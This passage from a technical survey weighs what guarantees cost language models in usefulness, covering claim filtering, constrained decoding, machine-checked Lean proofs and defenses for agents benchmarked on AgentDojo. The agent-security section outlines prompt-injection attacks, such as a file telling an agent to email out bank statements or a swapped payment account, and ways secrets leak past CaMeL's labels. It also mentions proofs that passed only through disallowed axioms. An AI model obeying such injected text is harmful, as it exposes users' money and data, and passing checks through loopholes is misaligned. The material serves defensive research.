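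*SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a system that translates instructions into formal logic, declines any instruction that looks unlike its calibration data. It limits how often it declines ordinary instructions. But no test on a finite sample can detect every unusual input, so the guarantee for the instructions it accepts depends on the filter detecting the important differences from the calibration data.

### Whether a shortened answer is still useful

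How useful an answer is after losing half its claims depends on which claims it loses. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, the biography of a Canadian journalist loses his date and place of birth and his award nominations but keeps his career, so it is still a fair summary. Another answer listed four people called John Estes, but after filtering it mentions only the blues musician, so it doesn't help someone looking for one of the others.

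Deletions break reasoning more easily, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining steps to be individually true and to make sense together. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that this requires knowing which steps depend on which, and that this information may be unavailable in practice.

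Chen and colleagues measured usefulness more directly than by counting claims or empty answers. They checked whether the filtered text still contained enough correct information to work out the answer. They applied this test only to answers that had passed it before filtering, which separates damage by the filter from mistakes the model had already made. At high targets, many outputs were empty, and every scoring method kept only a limited share of the true claims.

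Larger scoring models did not reliably help. As a scorer, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 preserved sufficient answers about as well as the 32-billion-parameter version. A still smaller model, trained to judge whether a passage supports a statement, matched or beat the language models. Chen and colleagues say it used less than a hundredth of the compute of gpt-oss-20b, one of the larger language models they used as a scorer, but their estimates for a single pass imply about a thirtieth. This kind of guarantee can therefore require little extra compute even when it greatly reduces coverage. GPT-5 nano, a small language model, judged whether each answer was sufficient, so the results don't measure whether a reader would have preferred the longer answer with its errors.

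## Experiments on guaranteed output formats and machine-checked code

Software can check the format of an output exactly, so a format is much easier to guarantee than the truth of a claim. Developers can enforce a format on any model whose token probabilities they control, without retraining it. A guarantee that a program works as intended is far stronger, but requires a separate mathematical proof for each program.

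### Constrained decoding, token by token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. In constrained decoding, the software first works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output under a given grammar. It then sets the probability of all the others to zero (masking) and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100% before picking a token.

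Suppose a company's chatbot directs customers to an office by writing JSON, a common data format, such as {"office": "Boston"}. The company has offices only in Boston and New Delhi, so the grammar allows only those two names. A customer in New Jersey asks for the nearest one. Without a mask the model might begin with "The", but the only legal first token is the opening brace, and the grammar also fixes everything else up to the name. The model then has a real choice:

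1. It gives "New" a probability of 65%, "Boston" 30% and all other tokens 5%. Both "New" and "Boston" can begin a valid name, so the mask removes only the last 5%. "New" now has 65/95, or 68%, and "Boston" has 32%.
2. If the software picks "New", the model gives "York" 98% and "Delhi" 2%. The grammar doesn't allow "New York", so the mask removes "York" and leaves "Delhi" with 100%.

The chatbot therefore sends this customer to New Delhi 68% of the time, although the model gave that answer a probability of only 1.3% (65% × 2%). If the software had chosen between the two complete answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, Boston would have come up 96% of the time. The mask checks only that a valid ending exists, however improbable. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) notes that sampling exactly from the complete valid outputs is intractable, so methods that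 try to correct this bias can only approximate exact sampling.

Even here the mask slightly raised the probability of the right answer, from 30% to 32%. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that a mask can never lower this probability if the grammar allows the right answer and the prompt and preceding reasoning are the same with and without the mask. At each step, the software divides the right token's probability by the total probability of all legal tokens, which is at most 1, so the result is never smaller. But in the proof, a correct answer in the wrong format counts as an error.

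### Whether format rules harm reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute by comparing free text with JSON and other formats on models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Format rules lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and stricter rules generally lowered it further. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a list, strict JSON sometimes raised accuracy.

Part of the loss came from the order of the output fields. On a task that involves joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before it had reasoned. GPT-4o mini, a newer model, lost less under a fixed JSON schema. It scored 91.7% on school maths problems, against 94.6% in free text, and did better on the last-letter task with the schema (86.1%) than in free text (83.1%).

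dottxt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software, replied in 2024 that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained runs had unequal prompts. To settle this, researchers have to vary the prompt and the mask separately. Lee and colleagues did so with six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, on three reasoning benchmarks and in four formats.

| Condition | Accuracy | Outputs in a valid format |
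|---|---|---|
| Free text | 61.5% | – |
| Prompt asks for a format, no mask | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Prompt asks for a format, with mask | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Asking for a format lowered the score by 4.2 points and enforcing it lowered the score by another 1.6, so the guarantee itself accounts for just over a quarter of the loss. The request mostly shortened the model's visible reasoning, and right answers became wrong most often where the length changed most. The last figure in the table is below 100%, probably because some outputs reached a length limit before they were complete.

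The loss had almost disappeared in some newer commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were more accurate with masked JSON than in free text, by 1.6 and 4.3 points respectively. GPT-5.4 nano also did slightly better with masked JSON, but a mask for XML, another data format, cut its score on maths problems from 88.9% to 29.5%. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered only JSON. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

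Other measurements disagree about how masking affects accuracy. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports that on competition maths, requesting a format lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, while masking seems to account for drops of about 30 points in some models. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with and without masking, keeping the prompt and format the same, and found that masking matched or improved accuracy. Much of the gain came from extra knowledge built into the grammar, such as the fact that joining the last letters of four names gives exactly four letters.

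These results are compatible if a mask does little harm when it covers only the answer after free reasoning, but more when it also covers the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues' figures for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, fit this explanation. On the last-letter task, the model averaged 77% when it had to reason inside a JSON field, and its scores varied greatly between prompts. When it reasoned freely and the mask covered only the final answer, it scored 89.9% with almost no variation.

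### Free reasoning before a constrained answer

Banerjee and colleagues' theorem on narrow grammars suggests the same remedy, and they built that remedy into a method called CRANE. The model writes freely until it produces an opening marker, "<<". The mask then applies until the model produces the closing marker, ">>". They tested nine open models on word problems that use variables instead of numbers, so the answer is a formula. The table gives results for four of these models, in percent.

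| Model | Free reasoning | Mask throughout | CRANE | Valid formulas with CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29 | 29 | 38 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21 | 13 | 31 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42 | 42 | 45 | 95 |
| QwQ-32B | 43 | 38 | 46 | 88 |

Across all nine, CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher than free reasoning and 3 to 18 points higher than masking the whole output. Free reasoning is the fairer baseline because it used nearly as many tokens as CRANE. The fully masked models wrote fewer than 40 tokens per answer, which left hardly any room to reason. On translating English arguments into formal logic, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32% with free reasoning, 39% with full masking and 46% with CRANE.

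The gain comes with a weaker guarantee. With CRANE, QwQ-32B produced a valid formula only 88% of the time, presumably because a model may never write the opening marker or may run out of tokens first. Lee and colleagues instead let the model answer in free text, then have it rewrite the answer under the mask in a second call. Two calls significantly improved accuracy over a single call in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, but used roughly twice as many tokens.

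The answer can still be wrong with either method. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a paper on small models, singles out this case as "wrong answer, valid schema". It is harder to catch than a broken format because the receiving software accepts the output.

### Type rules for generated programs

Format rules are more directly useful in programming, where an invalid program doesn't run. Languages like TypeScript give each value a type, such as number or text, and the compiler rejects programs that mix them up. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, found that type errors caused 94% of the compilation failures in model-written TypeScript, so they built a mask that enforces types as well as grammar. In one example, the model has written "parseInt(num", but parseInt needs text and num is a number. The mask blocks an ending that would pass the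 number unchanged, and allows ".toString()", which converts it to text.

With the restriction, compilation errors in new programs and translations fell by 75% on one benchmark of short problems and by 52% on another. More programs also passed their tests, so the restriction increased usefulness by this measure. On the first benchmark, the pass rate rose from 79.6% to 81.8% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 29.1% to 30.2% for Gemma 2 2B. The gain was larger for repairing programs that didn't compile, where Gemma 2 2B's pass rate rose from 11.6% to 20.9%. Generation took 39% to 52% longer on average.

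However, the comparison favoured the mask. The software supported only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the mask and used the mask only to replace those that didn't. The mask therefore couldn't break a working program, and each program that failed to compile got a second attempt that the unrestricted baseline didn't get.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* when they applied the same mask to every program from the first token. Unrestricted generation scored higher in all 24 comparisons, although two of the differences were not statistically significant. Qwen2.5 32B passed the tests on 82.3% of problems without the mask and 72.3% with it.

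The mask did harm because it blocked valid code. Its type checker rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without a mask. TypeScript lets a program call a function defined further down, but the mask doesn't. In one case the model was about to call isPalindrome, which it would normally have defined later. The mask stopped it after "is", so it wrote isNaN, an existing function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases the model repeated itself until time ran out.

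Biagiola and colleagues then tried a grammar for TOML, a simple settings-file format, that blocks no valid output. It raised Gemma 2 2B's exact matches from 31.3% to 48.1% and Qwen2.5 32B's from 40.3% to 41.3%, and left the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder-Next at 62.5%. When they changed one rule to forbid the optional space before an equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next fell to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. Whether a grammar helps or hurts thus depends heavily on whether it blocks valid outputs that the model would normally write.

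### Programs with a proof

Type rules exclude some kinds of error, while a full proof excludes every departure from a written specification. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, introduced a benchmark of 189 small tasks in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. One task is to remove the element at position k from a list. It has four parts:

- The specification states what must be true of the input and the output. Here k must be smaller than the length of the list. The result must be one element shorter, the elements before k must stay the same, and every later element must move forward one place.
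- The program is a single line that calls a built-in function.
- The proof is an argument that the output meets all three conditions for every list and every valid k.
- The checker is software that verifies each step of the proof, so users don't have to trust the model that wrote it.

A test can confirm that a program turns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] into [1, 2, 4, 5] when asked to remove the item at position 2, counting from 0. A proof also covers the lists that nobody tested. But a system that releases only proved programs has to withhold a correct program when it can't find a proof, so it completes fewer tasks.

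At first that loss was very large. In tests by Ye and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, the best general model, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but found a proof for only 4.9% in one attempt. Requiring proofs would have cut its coverage by about 68 percentage points.

### Success rates by language

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, measured the same ability in three languages by giving nine models formal specifications and asking for a program with a proof. Each model usually had five attempts per task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The last column covers only the tasks from Verina, which are nearly the same in all three languages.

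| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models | Best single model, Verina tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% | 76.4% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 30.9% | 44.3% | 30.7% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% | 15.3% |

The paper's headline figures are in the middle column, where each task gets at least 45 attempts in total. The first column is more relevant to a buyer who uses one model.

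In Dafny and Verus, the model adds hints to the program, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop, and an automatic solver completes the proof. In Lean, the model has to write much more of the proof itself. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its proofs must also show that no number becomes too large for its allotted storage.

### Progress in 2026

Scores on Verina in Lean have since risen steeply. *P³* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent that could run Lean and revise its work, with and without a method for planning the program and proof together. *Eureka* (2026) compared four newer agent systems: Aristotle, Aleph Prover, EasyProver and Eureka itself.

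| Date | System | Verina tasks proved |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, one attempt | 4.9% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, five attempts | 15.3% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 with Lean tools | 68.8% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 with joint planning | 74.6% |
| November 2026 | Each of four agent systems | at least 84.7% |

The rows differ in effort and in whether the system also had to write the program, so only the broad trend is reliable. Feedback from the checker seems to explain much of the rise. According to *Eureka*, general-purpose models proved only 10.6% to 19.6% of the tasks even with 128 attempts each, whereas all four agent systems revise their proofs using Lean's error messages.

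The loss of coverage on small programs has fallen from about 68 points to at most 15.3, which is the lead an unrestricted system would have over these agents if it solved every Verina task. Measuring the exact gap would require testing the same system with and without the proof requirement. *AxDafny* (2026) warns that scores from ordinary tests and rates of successful verification are not directly comparable, even on the same contest problems.

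Results in Verus still look poor, but the tool may be the reason. Given the code and specification for 1,007 contest problems in Rust, the best model proved 13.95% in Verus on its first attempt. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated the problems into Lean and let agents write the proofs there. Every current frontier model they tried proved nearly all of a sample of ten problems. The sample is tiny, and agents get more than one attempt, but the result suggests that Lean's low success rates in 2025 were not a lasting feature of the language.

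Whole software projects are harder. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on writing 43 multi-file projects and proving them correct. The best agent met over 80% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects (63%). A rule requiring all of a project's proofs before release would block the other 16. Agents often failed to find the facts that several parts of a project depend on, or to keep the whole project consistent. The benchmark leaves out most programs that run several processes at once, which are hard to verify.

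Agents do better when the code already exists and they only have to prove facts about it. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Fable 5 solved 96 of 100 such tasks from real projects without special software, and all 100 with it. With the same software, Claude Opus 5 also solved all 100 under the benchmark's rules, for $118 in total, but only 89 of its solutions passed a stricter check that rejects proofs relying on disallowed axioms (statements accepted without proof).

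### Errors in the specification

A proof covers only what the specification states. If the specification in the list example left out its last condition, a program that turned [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] into [1, 2, 0, 0] would still have a valid proof. Most benchmark specifications also omit speed. *P³* notes that agents sometimes met a Verina specification with an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with input size. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) shows that agents can prove that a faster program gives the same results as the original. The agents found verified improvements for 156 of the 189 Verina tasks. The median speed-up was only 12%.

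Bursuc and colleagues checked five random successes by hand for each language and source of problems. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. Roughly a quarter of the inspected programs therefore had a valid proof of something other than what the problem's author intended. The success rates would be correspondingly lower if only proofs of the intended property counted. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) later excluded most of the benchmark's Lean problems because of how their specifications were produced, often by a language model working from informal text or code.

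Models can also make mistakes when they write the specification themselves. In Ye and colleagues' tests, only 52.3% of o3's specifications were neither looser nor stricter than the reference. If a user asks for a program in plain English and the model writes the specification, the user therefore needs a separate check that the specification matches the request.

In practice that check often relies on ordinary tests. Serbanuta and colleagues checked their rewritten specifications against the benchmark's test suites and reviewed the ones without test suites by hand. They also ran the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched that of the original Rust program.

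## Benchmark tests of agents bound by enforced security rules

Software around an agent can guarantee that untrusted text never determines what the agent does, but it also stops some tasks that the user wants done. Most measurements of this loss use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: 40 in an office workspace with email, a calendar and files, 21 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. AgentDojo also supplies prompt injections to place in the data the agent reads, so testers can count both completed tasks and successful attacks.

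### Two models and an interpreter

The usual design divides the work between two language models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools. Untrusted text goes only to the reader, which can't call tools. A team at Google DeepMind developed this 2023 idea into a system called CaMeL (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). CaMeL's planner writes a short program, and a special interpreter runs it, tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before each tool call.

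Suppose a user asks such an agent to pay the bill in a file called december.txt:

1. The planner, which has seen only this request, writes a program with four steps: open the file, ask the reader which account the bill names, ask the reader how much is due, and send that amount to that account.
2. The interpreter opens the file and labels its text as untrusted, because other people can write to the file.
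3. The reader returns an account number and an amount. The interpreter labels both as untrusted too, because they come from the file.
4. Before sending the money, the interpreter checks the policy for payments, which requires a trusted recipient. This recipient is untrusted, so the interpreter refuses the payment or asks the user to approve it.

If the file contains an attacker's instruction to email out the user's bank statements, the agent doesn't send them. The program has no step that sends email, and the planner can't add one because it never receives the instruction. This protection is called control-flow integrity, and in this case it makes the agent no less useful to the user.

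But an attacker could change only the account number. The program would stay the same, and the money would go to the attacker unless the policy stopped it. The DeepMind team pointed out this weakness in the original two-model design, using the example of an attacker who replaces a colleague's email address in meeting notes.

The policy therefore has to block the genuine bill too. The interpreter checks only labels, and the real and forged account numbers have the same label, so it can't distinguish the two cases, much like the classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem. The task can go ahead only with information from outside the file, such as the user typing the account number in the request, or looking at the number in the file and endorsing it.

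Cruder rules block more tasks. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analyses a rule that removes every tool an injection could misuse once the agent has read any untrusted text. Dongol proves that injected tool calls then can't reveal anything the task wouldn't have revealed anyway, assuming, among other things, that each injection triggers a single call. However, the agent can't reply to an email, because it loses the ability to send as soon as it reads the message.

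### CaMeL's published score and later tests

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, so CaMeL solved about one-twelfth fewer tasks.

CaMeL also uses more compute. With GPT-4o, it needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). When *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer, adding an extra check raised the cost of 17 tasks from $5.40 to $11.57.

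Two later studies each ran CaMeL on one AgentDojo suite and found much larger losses. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested it on the banking suite, running each task three times. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) tested it on the Slack suite, running each task once. Both compared CaMeL's performance with its policies on and off. With policies off, CaMeL still separates the planner from the reader but no longer checks where the data in a tool call came from.

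| Suite | Model | Solved, policies off | Solved, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Slack | Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 of 21 (71%) | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Slack | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 (76%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Slack | GPT-5.4 | 17 of 21 (81%) | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Slack | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 21 (62%) | 4 of 21 (19%) |

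CaMeL lost between 44% and 71% of its successes when the policies were enforced, whereas the published loss is about 8%. Part of the difference comes from the choice of suites, because the next step depends on untrusted data far more often in banking and Slack than in workspace and travel. But this can't explain the whole difference. Even if CaMeL solved all 60 workspace and travel tasks, adding 6 banking tasks and 6 Slack tasks would bring its total to only 72 of 97, or 74%, which is below the published score.

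The published score most likely doesn't count a blocked action as a failure, since 77% is close to what the later studies found with policies off. If so, the 7-point drop is roughly the effect of dividing the work between two models. The loss is much larger when the software also enforces its policies and no user is there to approve exceptions.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues read the CaMeL paper differently in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). They say that it counted only tasks completed without any approval, and compared them with those completed by an undefended agent that in effect had unlimited approvals. That could be true only if the CaMeL paper's policies were considerably looser than those in the later tests.

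*SecureClaw* (2026) also found a large loss when it ran CaMeL on all four suites through an adapter. CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks (30%). This evidence is weaker because the adapter may have caused some of the failures.

The size of the loss is uncertain because the suites are small. For GPT-5.2 on banking, Garby and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 67% ± 23 points with policies off and 38% ± 27 points with policies on, which overlap. Running each task three times barely narrows the intervals, since a policy that blocks a task will usually block it every time. They mostly reflect uncertainty about how well the 16 tasks represent banking tasks in general. On these 16 tasks the loss is clear, and both models succeeded in 18 of 48 runs with policies on.

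### FIDES and the cost of hidden data

FIDES is a similar system from Microsoft, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Its planner works one step at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance. It sees trusted results in full, but the software replaces each untrusted result with a variable name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or ask the reader model about them. It can also read the contents itself, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments.

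A user might ask an agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting. The planner can't know in advance whether to create the event. FIDES can restrict the reader to answering yes or no, so the planner receives only one bit of information from the untrusted emails, which gives an attacker very little influence. The policy can then allow the planner to act on the answer. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it.

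The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack. The ordinary agent has a single model that reads everything. The last row is an average weighted by the number of tasks in each suite.

| Suite | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies | FIDES, no policies | FIDES, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
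| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| All | 81.9 | 40.8 | 61.0 | 51.7 |

FIDES with policies has a task completion rate about 30 points lower than the ordinary agent without them. About 21 of those points are lost because FIDES hides data in variables, and only 9 because of the policy checks. Adding the same policies to an ordinary agent lowers its completion rate by 41 points, because after it reads its first untrusted email, all its later decisions count as untrusted. Travel tasks are the exception, since the policies allow most travel tools even after the agent has read untrusted text.

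Without the policies, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With them, none succeeded against either, not counting cases that Costa and colleagues excluded because the benchmark had scored them wrongly or the policies allowed them.

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, has a narrower guarantee than CaMeL. Its policies check whether untrusted text influenced the decision to call a tool, but they don't check the call's arguments, so an account number from an untrusted file can still end up in a payment the user asked for. This is one reason FIDES's 52.5% on banking isn't directly comparable with CaMeL's 38%.

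The choice of policy can matter as much as the choice of agent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) enforced two policies on the same GPT-4o agent, which completed 33.2% of tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under a policy based on where each piece of data came from.

### Endorsement in practice

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Their machine-checked proof in Lean shows that untrusted data can't affect trusted results in LLMbda, except by changing whether a program finishes or through an explicit endorsement. CaMeL has no comparable proof, and the team found ways for secrets to leak past its labels. For example, CaMeL updates a variable's label only when a line of the program changes the variable. If a secret determines that the line doesn't run, the variable keeps its public label even though its unchanged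 value reveals the secret.

Randori's planner first tests its program on a simulated bank, so that it can correct errors without seeing real data. The planner, not the user, also decides whether to write endorsements into the program. In the bill example, it could mark the account number from the file as trusted before anyone has looked at the file.

With enforcement always on, Randori solved 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2. CaMeL solved 32 with its policies off and 18 with them on. When Garby and colleagues switched off endorsement for two other models, Qwen3.7-plus fell from 36 solved runs to 30 and MiMo-v2.5 from 31 to 26. Three of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which enforcement blocks without an endorsement.

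Garby and colleagues describe this as security at essentially no cost in usefulness, but Randori is under a weaker restriction than CaMeL. It enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planner can exempt data from those. MiMo-v2.5 is the only model with results for every version:

| Agent with MiMo-v2.5 | Banking runs solved, of 48 |
|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 |
| Randori, no endorsement | 26 |
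| Randori, endorsement allowed | 31 |
| CaMeL, policies off | 34 |

With policies on, Randori beats CaMeL by 13 runs, 5 of which are due to endorsement. The other 8 probably come from the smaller set of policies and from differences in how the two agents work.

Endorsement also allowed the only 2 of 1,296 attacks that succeeded against Randori. Both used the same combination of task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. With endorsement switched off, Randori blocked this attack but also couldn't complete the task when the file was genuine.

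The total of 1,296 overstates the importance of the policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs an action that the planner's program would never include, so the two-model design usually stops the attack by itself. There were two exceptions when CaMeL ran without policies. When asked to follow a file's instructions precisely, its planner wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, which let the file's contents determine the action.

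### Type checks on the Slack suite

Zhou and colleagues built ELBA, a system in which the agent writes programs in Haskell. In this language, a function's type shows what effects it can have, such as writing a file or using the network. Before a program runs, a compiler rejects it if its types break the rules. For untrusted data, ELBA uses an existing Haskell library that lowers an agent's privileges to match whatever it reads. A helper agent can therefore read a web page and still use the tools that its lower privileges allow, whereas CaMeL's reader has no tools.

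ELBA loses less usefulness than CaMeL, but still a lot. With policies on, the number of Slack tasks it completed, out of 21, fell from 18 to 10 with Claude Opus 4.7, from 16 to 9 with Opus 4.8, from 16 to 10 with GPT-5.4 and from 14 to 8 with Claude Sonnet 5. Garby and colleagues cite an earlier version called TypeGuard, which fell from 15 to 8. With only 21 tasks, the ranking of the two systems is uncertain for some models. For example, the 95% interval for ELBA's lead over CaMeL with Opus 4.8 runs from −7 to +34 points. ELBA also took about three times as long to run.

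The policies made no difference to security on AgentDojo's own attacks in this study, because every model resisted all 105 without them. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case, in which a helper agent carries out any injection it encounters. With policies on, ELBA resisted all 735 attacks with every model and completed 40% to 48% of the users' tasks. With policies off, it resisted 58% to 84% of the attacks and completed 67% to 76% of the tasks. For a model that already resists most injections, the policies mainly protect against stronger attacks than those in the benchmark, but they also make the agent less useful for ordinary tasks.

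Writing typed programs doesn't seem to be the main cause of the lost usefulness. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tested a similar system based on the language Scala. On simulated customer service tasks, three models' success rates were 0.8 to 3.7 points higher when they wrote typed programs than when they called tools in the usual way. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, the one model tested solved 41.7% with typed programs and 43.3% with the usual tool calls. On AgentDojo, where untrusted data matters more, the system completed about as many tasks as CaMeL.

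### Approvals as part of the cost

None of these scores count the approvals an agent requests from its user, and Kolluri and colleagues argue that real agents already request many. GitHub Copilot Chat in the code editor VS Code, for example, asks for approval before any tool call that does more than read. The realistic alternative to an agent with a guarantee may therefore be one that asks before every consequential action, rather than one that acts freely.

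They propose two measures. One is the share of tasks an agent completes with no approvals, or with at most a given number. The other is the total number of approvals across all tasks it completes. Both assume that the user approves every request, which is reasonable in tests without attacks.

They also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner can take the policies into account. The planner must justify opening a variable before it does so. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

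The table gives their AgentDojo results with GPT-5. The ordinary agent without policies asks before every consequential action, and the other three ask only when an action would break a policy.

| Agent | Completed, unlimited approvals | Completed, no approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent, policies | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
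| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

When no user is available to approve actions, the ordinary agent with policies loses 28.9 points, compared with 7.3 for PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA completes 79.5% of tasks if it can ask for one approval in each. By this measure, a guarantee can make an agent more useful, because the user has to answer far fewer questions.

PRUDENTIA without approvals also matches the 72.3% scored by an ordinary agent that never has to wait for one. This would suggest that the guarantee does not reduce usefulness, but the baseline looks low. The same ordinary agent scored 72.2% with the much older GPT-4o, and Costa and colleagues' ordinary agent scored about 82% with GPT-4o. Against a baseline of 82%, PRUDENTIA would lose about 9 points. Its benefit also depends on the model, since with GPT-4o it completed fewer tasks without approvals than FIDES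 (42.5% against 50.3%).

The number of approvals can also be misleading. It covers only completed tasks, so an agent that fails more often appears to ask less. FIDES with GPT-4o needed only 7.8 approvals, but it completed 56% of tasks even with unlimited help. Each approval request also counts equally, although checking a long email for hidden instructions takes more care than checking one payment. An injection that the user misses in an endorsed email can influence every later action, whereas separate approvals would give the user a chance to notice each of those actions.

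Security also depends on exactly what the user approves. In one of Dongol's examples, approving a reply lets the agent send one message with any content, so an injection can use the approval to send private data instead of the reply. Approving the exact message prevents this leak, although an attacker who can see the timing of each step may still learn whether the private data matches the approved reply. Willison worries that people who face constant approval requests will start to approve everything, and the CaMeL paper lists the burden of these requests among the system's limitations.

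Reducing the number of approvals requires more compute. With GPT-4o, FIDES cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much per task as the ordinary agent with policies, depending on the suite, and PRUDENTIA cost 3.8 to 10.3 times as much. These amounts are small, since PRUDENTIA's average was at most 6.3 cents per task, and Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce the cost.

### Losses by design and losses from weak engineering

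One way to separate the two kinds of loss is to remove the model's mistakes. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) ran the correct tool calls for each AgentDojo task through policy-enforcing software, which allowed every necessary call in 91 of the 97 tasks. Five of the other six were Slack tasks that involve inviting a new user whose email address appears only on a web page. The policy blocks these by design, because an attacker could have changed the address. The sixth was a banking task that failed because the policy didn't cover the wording of a request to change a scheduled payment, which better engineering could fix.

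The loss is small partly because the protection is weaker. The same policy blocked 523 of 588 attacks (89%), but only 79 of 120 in travel. It checked destinations and the user's intent but not content, so an attacker could still, for example, have the agent post a hotel review.

Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on untrusted data. It does in 20 of the 97 tasks: 9 in Slack, 7 in banking, and 2 each in workspace and travel. An ideal model under their policies could complete the other 77, or 79%, with no help from the user. It could probably also complete some of the 20, for example by using yes-or-no answers from the reader. A policy that also checks the arguments of each call would block more tasks, including some payments whose recipient comes from a file.

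FIDES with GPT-4o completed 51.7% of tasks, so at least 27 percentage points of its shortfall came from weak engineering or a weak model. Costa and colleagues found that the planner sometimes mixed up variable names or made unnecessary calls. In one Slack task, it requested a list of channels although the user had already named the right one. Reading the list made its later decisions untrusted, so the policy blocked the task.

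CaMeL also has avoidable failures. Its planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, and AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't specify what that output looks like. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL agents needed these details to be reasonably useful, and describes adding them as a modest job that developers do once per set of tools. Randori's planner had to write in a language that no model had seen in training and that has no built-in error recovery.

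PRUDENTIA's 72.7% with GPT-5 is within 7 points of the 79% that needs no help from the user, which suggests that better planning and a stronger model can recover most of these avoidable losses. But better planning can't establish whether the account number in december.txt is genuine, so the user has to check it against a source that the attacker can't change.

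## Scaling studies of models trained under a guarantee

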